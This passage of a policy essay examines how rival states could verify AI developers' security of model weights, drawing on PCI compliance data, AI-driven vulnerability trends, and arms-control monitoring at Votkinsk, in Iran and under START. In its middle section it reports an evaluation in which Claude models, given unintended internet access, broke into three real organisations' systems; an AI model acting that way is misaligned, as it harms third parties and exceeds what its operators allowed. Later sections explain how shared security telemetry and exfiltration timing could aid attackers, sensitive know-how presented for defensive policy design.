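| Verizon's 2015 report | About 20% |
| Verizon's 2014 report | 11.1% |
| Verizon's 2013 report | 7.5% |

The figure for 2019 comes from Security Management's *Payment Problems*, the figure for 2017 from Security Magazine's *Is Payment Card Security Slipping?* (2018), and the figures for 2015 and 2016 from Verizon. The older figures come from Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015) and Digital Transactions.

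These shares give a rough rate of decay. If every firm was fully compliant at its last annual assessment, the interim assessment came six months later and failures arrived at a steady rate, the 2019 result would mean that the average firm broke some part of the standard after about 140 days. The 2016 result would mean about 310 days. Some firms had probably never been fully compliant, in which case real decay is slower. But even in the best year in these data, more than four in ten firms failed between annual assessments.

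The figures are old and come from card processors and shops, not AI laboratories. The standard also counts a firm as failing if it misses a single requirement, even a fairly minor one. Still, these firms knew the standard and that assessors would return, and they could lose business by failing, so their results are hard to dismiss. Verizon reported in 2017 that no organisation whose card breach it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Investigators look harder after a breach than assessors do before one, so this overstates the link between non-compliance and breaches, but 0% is still far below the half of firms usually found fully compliant.

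### What AI changed in 2026

AI tools now find software flaws much faster than before. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. A clean scan therefore goes out of date sooner, even if the developer changes nothing.

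The flaws AI finds also tend to be more serious. Half of those Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google suggests this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at sensitive software. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access tools. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven days.

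Attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's July finding that attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said people often confuse the explosion in AI-driven discovery with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized".

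This may not last. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has identified using an exploit that it believes AI helped develop for a previously unknown flaw. Google may have stopped that attack before it spread.

For now, the greater strain is on the people who fix flaws. The median organisation in Verizon's data faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that the number of reported flaws is rising while the capacity to fix them stays flat, and that the backlog has forced some bug-reporting programmes to close. In response, FedRAMP's new rules tell cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate any exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

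Software for running AI models has these flaws too. Google counted 212 disclosed in 2026 in tools such as vLLM and Ollama. Nearly a quarter were of types that can let an outsider get past a firewall or, in some cases, extract saved copies of a model. The largest developers probably run mostly their own software, so these flaws may not affect them. But fewer outsiders examine private software, and its flaws may never appear in a public catalogue.

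If new flaws doubled the rate at which the hypothetical developer's control fails, from once per 180 days to once per 90, the control would be broken 76% of the time with yearly checks, up from 57%. With three-day checks, it would be broken 1.6% of the time, up from 0.8%. The real effect is surely smaller, because most new flaws don't affect any given company and many controls don't depend on software. Still, faster discovery of flaws most weakens certificates that rely on long intervals between checks.

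### What is known about AI developers

No public data series measures how quickly security decays at an AI developer. Outsiders don't know how often controls fail at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, how long the failures last, or whether either is improving. They have only a few disclosed incidents as evidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case with unusually clear dates. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to find secret information on a simulated network. It ran some of these tests with Irregular, an outside testing company. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Three Claude models went on to break into the systems of three real organisations.

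The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It informed the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The wrong setting therefore remained in place for at least 12 weeks after it first caused harm, and perhaps 16.

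Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find the problem in 141,006 test runs. A review was evidently likely to find the failure, but nobody had looked earlier. Anthropic began the review because of news from a competitor, not on a regular schedule. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped.

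This is only indirect evidence about weights, because the tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and the company presumably watches its weights more closely. It may not strictly be decay, since the connection may have been open from the start. But it shows how an arrangement with a new partner can go wrong while each side believes it is secure, and an assessment limited to Anthropic's own clusters would not have covered it.

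Developers have also changed their own rules. In May 2025, about a week before first applying its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, roughly employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights. A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

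To their credit, both companies published these changes, and there are reasonable arguments for them. Stopping a trusted engineer is very hard, and a standard that no company can meet is of little use. But a foreign government would still have less protection than it thought, and no security scan would have revealed this. If its agreement referred to "the developer's ASL-3 standard" without fixing a version, the developer could remain fully compliant throughout. A certificate should therefore name the exact version of the rules, and lapse if the developer changes them.

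### Minutes to copy, months to notice

Security usually decays over weeks or months, but a theft can take only minutes or hours. Transferring one terabyte of data takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a speed that is not unusual inside a data centre. At 100 megabits a second, closer to an ordinary office connection, it takes about 22 hours.

A three-day check would catch the emergency account quickly by the standards of this field, but at the faster speed, somebody using the account could copy a terabyte more than 300 times before the check ran. Even an hourly check would leave time for four copies. An outsider who receives a weekly report or has to travel to the site cannot interrupt a theft like this. Only an automatic control at the developer can, by blocking the transfer or cutting the connection within minutes.

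A limit on outgoing data can give inspectors more time to detect a theft. If the cluster could send out no more than about 30 megabits a second in total, a terabyte would take about three days to transfer, and checks every three days would have a reasonable chance of catching the transfer before it finished. At 3 megabits a second, it would take a month. Several terabytes would take longer, although a thief could save time by compressing the weights or taking a less precise copy. Because the limit can also decay, it should be checked more often than any other control.

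An outside inspection can also detect a spy during the long period before the copying starts. A quarterly inspection could find a spy who spends 122 days inside a network, if the inspector has the right records and knows where to look. Outsiders should therefore insist that the developer keep its access and traffic logs for well over a year. If the developer keeps only 90 days of logs, a yearly inspector will have no logs for about nine months of the year.

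Even after a theft, an outside check can help others learn of it sooner. A government that has accepted limits on its own AI development because it trusts a developer's security would want to know about a theft within days, rather than at the next annual assessment.

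## What continuous assurance between rival states would require

A government that relies on a rival state's developer to keep model weights secure is in a harder position than an American agency buying cloud services. The verifier (the state or body that checks) has to assume that the host (the state whose developer it checks) may deceive it, and the host has to assume that inspectors will spy, since the verifier's own intelligence service may be the most likely to steal the weights. The verifier also lacks the penalties that back the earlier schemes. The US government can sue a defence contractor over a false affirmation, and FedRAMP can revoke a certification, but no court can make a great power keep an agreement, and great powers can leave most arms treaties on a few months' notice.

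The host has its own reason to prevent theft, which is unusual in arms control. A state that has promised not to build a missile may still want one, but hardly any state wants a rival to steal its best AI model. The host could still have reasons to lie about its security. Security is expensive, admitting a weakness invites attack, and a government that has already lost the weights may prefer to keep quiet. It might also keep an undeclared copy for its armed forces, which would worry the verifier as much as a stolen one because both would run outside the agreement.

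### Six requirements

Both governments first need a standard they would interpret in the same way. RAND's security levels are awkward for this because SL4 and SL5 describe defences against the most capable states. The host would be promising that it could withstand the verifier, and only an attack would fully test that promise. Agreeing on observable conditions is safer, like those an auditor might attach to a certificate for the two-person rule.

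The host then has to declare a perimeter, meaning the buildings, machines and copies that the standard covers. The hypothetical developer left its test server off the list by accident, but a rival might leave one off on purpose. The verifier therefore needs a way to look outside the perimeter, such as a yearly quota of visits to undeclared sites.

Neither side will trust the other's monitoring equipment. The verifier can't rely on pictures from a camera the host supplied, and the host will suspect a hidden transmitter in one the verifier supplied. One remedy is for the verifier to deliver ten identical units. The host picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart to look for bugs. If the verifier has bugged two or more units, at least one of them is among the nine. If it has bugged only one, there is a 10% chance that the host installs that unit and finds nothing. This assumes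 that the host's engineers would recognise a bug, which is doubtful with a modern chip.

Equipment also raises false alarms. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so if one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, a single control produces about nine a year. The verifier needs the right to an explanation of each alarm, through steps agreed in advance: a question, a written answer by a deadline, a look at the relevant record and, if the alarm is still unexplained, a visit. Otherwise the verifier has to either ignore alarms or treat each one as a violation.

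No major power is likely to accept all this from a rival that refuses the same treatment, so the arrangement has to be reciprocal. But even with equal numbers of inspectors, a side whose models are a year ahead would expose more valuable secrets, and it would probably want something extra in return.

The sixth requirement is a rule for what happens when monitoring stops and breaks continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets a verifier rule out unobserved change since the last confirmed state. The agreement should specify how long the host has to repair a break, what inspectors may re-examine afterwards, and when the other side may suspend its own obligations.

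### Thirteen years at the gates of Votkinsk

American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant for 13 years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The plant, at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, so a satellite photograph of a canister leaving the plant could not show which missile was in it.

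The inspectors arrived in July 1988 and watched the gates around the clock until the end of May 2001. The treaty allowed up to 30 of them at a time, so a team always at full strength would have spent almost 390 person-years at one plant. Soviet inspectors meanwhile watched a factory at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

The Americans monitored the perimeter and exits with scales, vehicle sensors, cameras and equipment for measuring length, so they did not need to enter the assembly halls. Vehicles too small or too light to carry a banned missile stage could drive on. The Soviet side had to declare larger loads, and the inspectors could have a missile canister opened and inspect it up to eight times a year.

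The most serious dispute was over CargoScan, an X-ray system the Americans brought to take images of the canisters, as the treaty allowed. The Soviet side worried that the images would reveal more about the SS-25 than was needed to rule out an SS-20, and the two governments had not agreed on how to operate the machine. In March 1990, about 20 months after the inspectors arrived, the plant shipped missiles without letting them take images. The United States protested, the two sides soon agreed on procedures, and scanning went ahead.

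The treaty survived this dispute partly because the inspectors had watched the missiles leave and knew how many canisters had gone out unscanned. If a host switched off a monitor for a week during a similar dispute over model weights, the verifier would have no such count of what it had missed.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible late in the Cold War. But monitoring the gates of a factory covers only what is made there. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from a different manufacturer. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

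### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

Monitoring in Iran broke down in stages, unlike at Votkinsk, where it ended on schedule. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted cameras, electronic seals and online enrichment monitors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The deal capped that share at 3.67%, well below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb.

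An enrichment monitor sits on a pipe that carries uranium gas. One detector counts the gamma rays typical of uranium-235, while sensors read the gas's pressure and temperature, which together show how much uranium of all kinds is in the pipe. The enrichment level is then:

E = k × C × T / P

Here C is the gamma-ray count rate, T the temperature, P the pressure and k a constant that inspectors set by calibration. The monitor continuously shows whether Iran is above the limit but reveals little about how its centrifuges work. A meter that measured only the volume of data leaving a cluster might appeal to rival states for the same reason.

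Iran cut back its cooperation in February 2021 to press Washington for sanctions relief. It stopped sharing camera recordings and monitor data with the agency. Under a temporary arrangement, the equipment kept running and Iran stored the recordings, promising to hand them over if the sanctions ended. This suspended continuity of knowledge, but inspectors might still have been able to restore it later by reviewing the recordings.

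That hope faded over the next 16 months. Sabotage at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there. Iran then removed all four and allowed no replacements for about half a year. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 more cameras and the enrichment monitors when the agency's board criticised it. About 40 cameras remained under Iran's older and more basic safeguards agreement. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, warned that he had only three or four weeks before the damage became irreparable. The agency later concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and could not restore it.

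Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium. In January 2023 they found particles at the Fordow plant enriched to almost 84%, when Iran had declared 60%. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation. After about four months of questions, the agency said its information was not inconsistent with this explanation and closed the matter. An agreement on weights would need a similar procedure for resolving unexpected findings, although it would have to be much faster.

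The agency lost this access too in June 2025. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States later joined. The agency withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. The text of its November 2026 report, in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes what followed. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

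A year later the inspectors had still not seen the Isfahan plant, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they had not returned to any of the bombed sites. The agency didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. It couldn't locate the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that it believed Iran had before the strikes. The agency normally aims to detect a diversion of unused material of this kind within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the uranium for 17 months.

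The agency's formal position is that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. As Tabnak points out, this does not prove that Iran diverted anything. But a verifier that has lost continuity of knowledge can conclude very little, even if the host has done nothing wrong.

### Why weights are harder to watch than missiles or uranium

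If inspectors do return to Iran, they can weigh the uranium and compare the result with their books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If all 440.9 kilograms were found untouched, the agency could be fairly confident that nobody had diverted any during the gap. The same accounting doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them without removing anything. If a cluster holds one copy of a model and a thief makes another elsewhere, inspectors still count one copy in the cluster, and nothing appears to be missing. Continuity of knowledge therefore matters more for weights than for uranium, and once it breaks, inspectors have no comparable way to restore it.

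A missile is also large and slow to move, and nobody can temporarily shorten it to pass an inspection. Between two checks of an AI developer, however, someone can switch off the two-person rule, copy the weights and switch the rule back on. The copy is easy to carry, since a terabyte of data fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook.

The bigger difficulty is probably where the evidence comes from. At Votkinsk the Americans read their own scales, but a cluster's list of accounts comes from the host's computer. An inspector therefore has to trust the software that produced the list, the operating system and the chips. She could ask to examine all of these, but doing so would teach her how to attack the cluster.

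Some of the protection around weights is physical, and that part resembles Votkinsk more closely because a data centre has walls, doors and a limited number of cables. If the host kept its unreleased models on an isolated network with one outgoing line, the verifier could watch the doors and put a jointly tested meter on the line without seeing any account names.

Gate-watching would not work for a model that serves customers from the same building. A token of text is about four bytes, so a service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out roughly four terabytes of legitimate text. The weights could leave in the same stream, and a meter that measured only volume might not show it. Gate-watching is therefore realistic for research clusters but poorly suited to most of a developer's commercial business.

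### What the proposals for AI would verify

Three detailed reports on verifying AI agreements have appeared since late 2024. They mostly cover how states use computing power, especially whether a data centre is secretly training a large model. They discuss the security of model weights mainly as a supporting measure, or because inspections must not expose the weights.

Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, would have inspectors first confirm where a country's AI chips are, then use cameras or features in the chips to make sure they stay there. This is continuity of knowledge applied to hardware, and it suits hardware well because a chip can't be in two places at once. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. According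 to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, inspectors could begin visiting data centres almost immediately if governments agreed, perhaps on the model of the START nuclear treaty. They could count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. Of these tasks, the security audit matters most for model weights, but it would need its own standard.

One of their ideas for limiting training could also slow the theft of model weights. They suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. If its outside connection carried no more than 3 megabits a second, a thief would need about a month to copy out a terabyte of weights. A thief with access to a hundred such groups could copy a different slice from each and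 finish in about seven hours, so the building would also need a limit on its total output.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They distinguish checking that declared work is what the host says it is from checking that there is no undeclared work. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide evidence even if the others failed. The last column below is inferred from how the layers work, since Baker and colleagues designed them for a different purpose.

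| Layer | How it would check the use of chips | What it might add about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Evidence that weights stay encrypted outside the chip |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with declared work | A count of data leaving the site, if placed on the outgoing line |
| Analog sensors | Power readings show whether declared work explains total use | Very little, because copying a file uses hardly any power |
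| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report undeclared work | Staff report a forgotten copy or a bypassed approval |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal hidden work | The night engineer explains what he does when the cluster fails |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden data centres | Agencies find the weights in somebody else's hands |

Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the layers that depend on chips and devices. The three layers that depend on people need less preparation and also look the most useful for model weights, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Reporting her own government to a rival is far riskier for an employee than reporting her employer to a regulator.

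Harack and colleagues cover a wider range of agreements, in five families, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI development. They call the host the Prover because it must prove its compliance. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that states will use AI for secret work and may still have to submit that work to verification. Even so, they think states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, with a serious effort. One scheme would combine verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could test claims without exposing the underlying secrets. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons.

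Weight security comes up more directly in Harack and colleagues' first family of agreements, in which one state gives another AI-related knowledge. The sender would want to verify that the recipient safeguards what it receives. Harack and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to remain the main limit on such agreements, even with better tools. A sender could at least refuse to hand anything over until it was satisfied, but a state that wants assurance about weights its rival already has does not have that option.

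The technical work in these reports would therefore solve only part of the problem. If inspectors could confirm that every large cluster was doing permitted work, a thief would have fewer places to run a stolen model at scale. But inspectors still would not know whether anyone had stolen a model, and designs meant for thousands of chips could miss a smaller copy running on a few machines. AVERI's AAL-4 would cover the whole developer, but it is not yet feasible.

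### Would states allow it?

Sceptics can point to the later history of Votkinsk. After the INF monitoring ended, American inspectors stayed at the plant under START until December 2009. The next treaty, New START, replaced the permanent presence with visits. Those visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. New START expired in February 2026, and according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the great powers have little interest in replacing it. If governments no longer accept foreign inspectors at missile plants, they may be even less willing to have them beside an unreleased AI model.

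A crisis would test the arrangement most, because the host would most fear spying just when the verifier most wanted reassurance, and the host could send the inspectors home within a day. Baker and colleagues reply that if a host stops cooperating, the verifier can presume, as in nuclear non-proliferation, that it is hiding a violation, and the agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about less formal arrangements, where a departure from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning.

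How much an interruption reveals depends on how often honest hosts interrupt monitoring too. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that the host is cheating. A cheating host would stop the monitoring in a given year with a probability of 50%, and an honest one with a probability of 10%, because of accidents, politics or a dispute like the one over CargoScan. If the monitoring stops, the chance that the host is cheating rises to:

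(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 21%

That is a warning, but the host would be innocent four times out of five. If honest hosts stopped the monitoring only 1% of the time, the same interruption would imply a 72% chance of cheating. The signal's value therefore depends on the rule on interruptions. Spare equipment, a short deadline for repairs and an agreed penalty would give honest hosts a reason to keep the monitoring running.

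In Iran, the loss of monitoring was never a clear warning. Iran's cuts to monitoring in 2021 and 2022 were at least partly a bargaining tactic, and the agency's inspectors left in June 2025 because other states were bombing the sites they inspected. The response was also slow. The board did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council until September 2026, 15 months after the inspectors left. A warning is useful only if the verifier can act on it before the host gains much. A state that has paused its own training runs might need to be able to restart them within weeks.

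The reply also works better against a cheating host than against a thief, because the monitoring may continue uninterrupted if a third country steals the weights through a weakness the host doesn't know about. On balance, the sceptics seem right about permanent foreign staff inside a leading developer, at least for now. Sealed meters at the edge of a site, with occasional visits to check the seals, would require less of the host and might stay in place through a bad year in relations.

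### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about anything as intrusive as continuous assurance. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to War on the Rocks, neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement.

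The publicly described agenda for the US-China talks does not include verifying security. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The incident channel might cover theft of model weights. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in the same article, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, and the governments have not publicly answered.

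Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. By 24 November neither government appeared to have announced the separate session of the dialogue due that month. At the same summit Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). A reciprocal deal between two countries need not count as globalist regulation, but Trump would have to accept that distinction.

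Even an incident channel would require domestic preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents to the government. China has more regulation but divides oversight among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin also put the annual budget of the main American federal body for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

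Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. If so, a promise to tell each other about stolen weights would be a more realistic next step than inspections. It would require no foreign staff or equipment on site. But each government would have to tell its main rival about an embarrassing loss, and could do so only if its developer had noticed the theft and reported it.

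## What security telemetry would reveal to a rival

A developer can report a theft through an incident channel only after noticing it. A verifier that wanted to judge for itself would have to ask for the developer's security telemetry. Those records would also help someone plan a break-in, and developers already argue with outside evaluators about publishing far less sensitive material.

### What the records contain

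The US Office of Management and Budget's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (May 2026) requires federal agencies to keep logs that let them determine who performed each operation, which network addresses communicated, and what data was read, changed or destroyed. The logs must also show changes in access rights and which machines joined or left the network. Agencies must keep the logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, because investigators use these details to reconstruct attacks.

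The table covers five common kinds of telemetry. Endpoints are the laptops, servers and other devices on the network, and endpoint software raises an alert when one behaves suspiciously.

| Telemetry | About people | About systems | About weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Who can reach the weights, who approves requests, when they work | Which machines hold the weights | Accounts that skip an approval |
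| Endpoint alerts | Whose devices raise alarms | Which security software runs where | Which behaviour goes unnoticed |
| Scan results | Which teams are slow to make repairs | Names and versions of software | Known flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Configuration records | Who has administrator rights | How machines connect, what each may do | Settings that have drifted |
| Door and camera logs | Faces, shifts, holidays | Layout of the building | Blind spots, doors that stay open |

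These records reveal more in combination. If the hypothetical developer gave a rival six months of access and door logs for the cluster with the two-person rule, the rival might notice that two employees give most of the second approvals. It might also notice that one of them approves requests within seconds at any hour, presumably without reading them. The door log would show when he is at work. The rival would then know whom to bribe or whose password to steal, even though every control had worked.

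Alerts would also show an intruder whether anyone had noticed him, which he normally can't tell. If his government received the alerts, he could try something fairly harmless, see whether an alert arrived, and adjust his methods. In the 2023 theft of Microsoft email, the State Department's own alert exposed the attackers. If they had been able to read it, they would have known that day to stop or hurry.

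The Office of Management and Budget treats logs as sensitive too. At the top level of its scale for rating agencies' logging, agencies encrypt their logs, give people access only when they need it, and require two approvals to retire old ones.

### The argument against sharing

Someone who thinks that rival states can never share this data could argue as follows:

1. Useful security data must show when a control fails.
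2. Data that shows this helps an attacker.
3. The rival that receives the data is a likely attacker.
4. No form of the data can show a failure without helping an attacker.

C: Therefore, a developer can't safely give a rival any useful security data.

The fourth premise depends partly on what cryptography can do, but the first three don't.

The first premise is close to true by definition. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the two-person rule is broken. If the developer sends an "all well" message every day whatever happens, the message tells the verifier nothing, and its estimate should stay at 10%. If a broken rule would stop the message nine times out of ten, and a working rule never would, then receiving the message lowers the estimate to:

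(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1%

The message is informative only because it would probably have been missing if the rule had failed. The premise doesn't specify how soon the verifier has to know. A verifier that only wants to confirm that the developer repairs lapses within a week can wait until after the repair, but one that would have to respond to a theft within days needs to know much sooner.

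Whether the data helps an attacker depends on the failure. Anyone can scan a public web server for known flaws, so a report that the server needs an update adds little to what a capable intelligence service could find out alone. But nobody outside the network can see the emergency account. An intruder already inside would learn exactly what to look for from a report sent while the account existed. Once the account was deleted, the report would be much less useful, though it would still show what engineers do during an outage. Data showing that the defences are strong might even discourage an attack, but a spy agency ordered to steal the best model may have no easier target.

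The third premise is harder to reject. A state whose own models are a year ahead has less reason to steal a rival's weights, but it might still want to tamper with those weights or learn how the rival trains its models. If the exchange is reciprocal, a state that exploits the data risks losing access to the other's data. That risk deters an attack only if the victim can tell who did it and how, which is not always possible. Microsoft, for example, never established how the attackers got its signing key.

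The host could instead send its data to an international body, as states do with nuclear inspectors. This would probably help, but the rival could try to place its own people there or break into the body's computers. Even an honest recipient can be hacked. Chinese hackers got into the State Department's email, and a third country might get into a Chinese developer's records just as easily if they were held in Washington.

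### Six hours of red

Suppose the two governments reduce the data as far as they can, so that the verifier receives only a coloured light and no logs or names. The light is green while every machine that holds the weights has all its critical security updates, and red otherwise.

Suppose a software company discloses a serious flaw at noon and releases an update. The light turns red. The developer's engineers test the update and install it everywhere, and at six the light turns green again. Six hours is fast, given that CISA allows federal agencies three days to fix even the most dangerous flaws. But for those six hours, the rival knows that a machine holding the weights is vulnerable. It can also guess which software is responsible, because the light changed just after the announcement. After a year of matching light changes to announcements, it would have a rough list of the software on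 the cluster and could look for unknown flaws in it.

The timing alone could be very valuable. Say the rival has an attack that takes a few minutes and works only while an update is missing. If the light is red for six hours in a 30-day month, an attack at a random moment has this chance of success:

6 / (30 × 24) = 0.8%

An attacker who can't see the light has a one in 120 chance of success on each attempt, and each failure might expose them. A rival that watches the light can wait for red and succeed almost every time, so a signal with only two possible values makes the attack about 120 times as likely to work.

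In practice, the advantage would usually be smaller. A prepared attacker would strike soon after a public disclosure anyway, and would still need a way into a cluster that accepts connections from only a few machines. Most attackers still take days, not hours, to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, but that time may keep falling. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that CISA tightened its deadlines partly because AI is shortening the time between an update's release and an attack.

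The light would help an attacker most when there had been no announcement. For example, if an engineer restored a machine from an old backup that lacked last month's updates, the red light would be the only clue to anyone outside the company that something was wrong.

The governments could agree to show the light a day late, so that the rival would learn of the six-hour lapse only after it was over. A day's delay wouldn't protect a developer that took a week to install an update, because the rival would learn of the lapse while it was still going on. A year of delayed signals could also show, for example, that repairs take four hours in March and thirty hours over New Year, and the rival could time an attack for the next holiday. A longer delay is safer for the host, but the verifier learns of serious failures later.

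### Missile telemetry under START

Washington and Moscow exchanged another kind of telemetry for years. Instruments on a test missile measure, for example, its acceleration, its temperature and when its stages separate, and the missile broadcasts this data during flight to receivers on land or at sea. The State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) uses "telemetry" to mean this broadcast data.

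The 1991 START I treaty set limits that depended partly on missile performance. To check compliance, each side had to estimate the throw-weight of the other's missiles (roughly, how heavy a load a missile can deliver) and count the warhead-carrying re-entry vehicles each missile released. Flight data made this easier, so each side gave the other recordings from every flight test of its intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

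The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* describes how the two countries exchanged missile-test data. Within 50 days of a test, the testing side handed over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, a guide to the data format, and a profile of the missile's acceleration. It had to list the times of any gaps in the tapes and explain them where possible. The other side then had 45 days to complain that a tape was incomplete or unreadable, and the testing side had 30 days to explain or send a better copy. Under an annex, the State Department's *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback*, the two countries also supplied each other with machines to play the tapes.

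START I also restricted encryption. A side could encrypt data only from retired missile types and from up to two tests a year of one existing type. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section after that section had separated from the rest of the missile, so data about how the stages worked always had to be readable.

Both sides had good reasons to accept this. They needed the data to check limits they cared about, and each received the same kind of data it gave. Each could also record the other's broadcasts, so handing over a false tape would have been risky. The testing side did not have to explain the format of data from inside a re-entry vehicle, which protected some of its most sensitive information. The recipient could not publish what it received without agreement, according to the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*.

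The next treaty, New START, was in force from 2011 until February 2026 and required much less. It didn't restrict new types of missile, so neither side needed flight data to check compliance. The two sides still agreed to exchange data on up to five launches a year "to promote openness and transparency", in the State Department's words. The treaty's joint committee, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, settled on one launch per side for each year from 2012 to 2019.

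Each side chose which one of its launches to share data from. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the US Department of Defense, let each side encrypt data from any launch it did not intend to consider for sharing and excluded all data from re-entry vehicles. The two sides exchanged recordings simultaneously, within 60 days of the committee's decision. The decision on 2015 launches came on 19 April 2016, so data from a test in early January 2015 might not have arrived until mid-June 2016, more than 17 months later.

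The exchange of missile-test telemetry shrank once no treaty limit depended on it. An agreement on model weights should therefore tie each piece of shared data to a specific commitment, because a general wish for openness seems to have produced data on about one old missile test a year.

### Why security data is different

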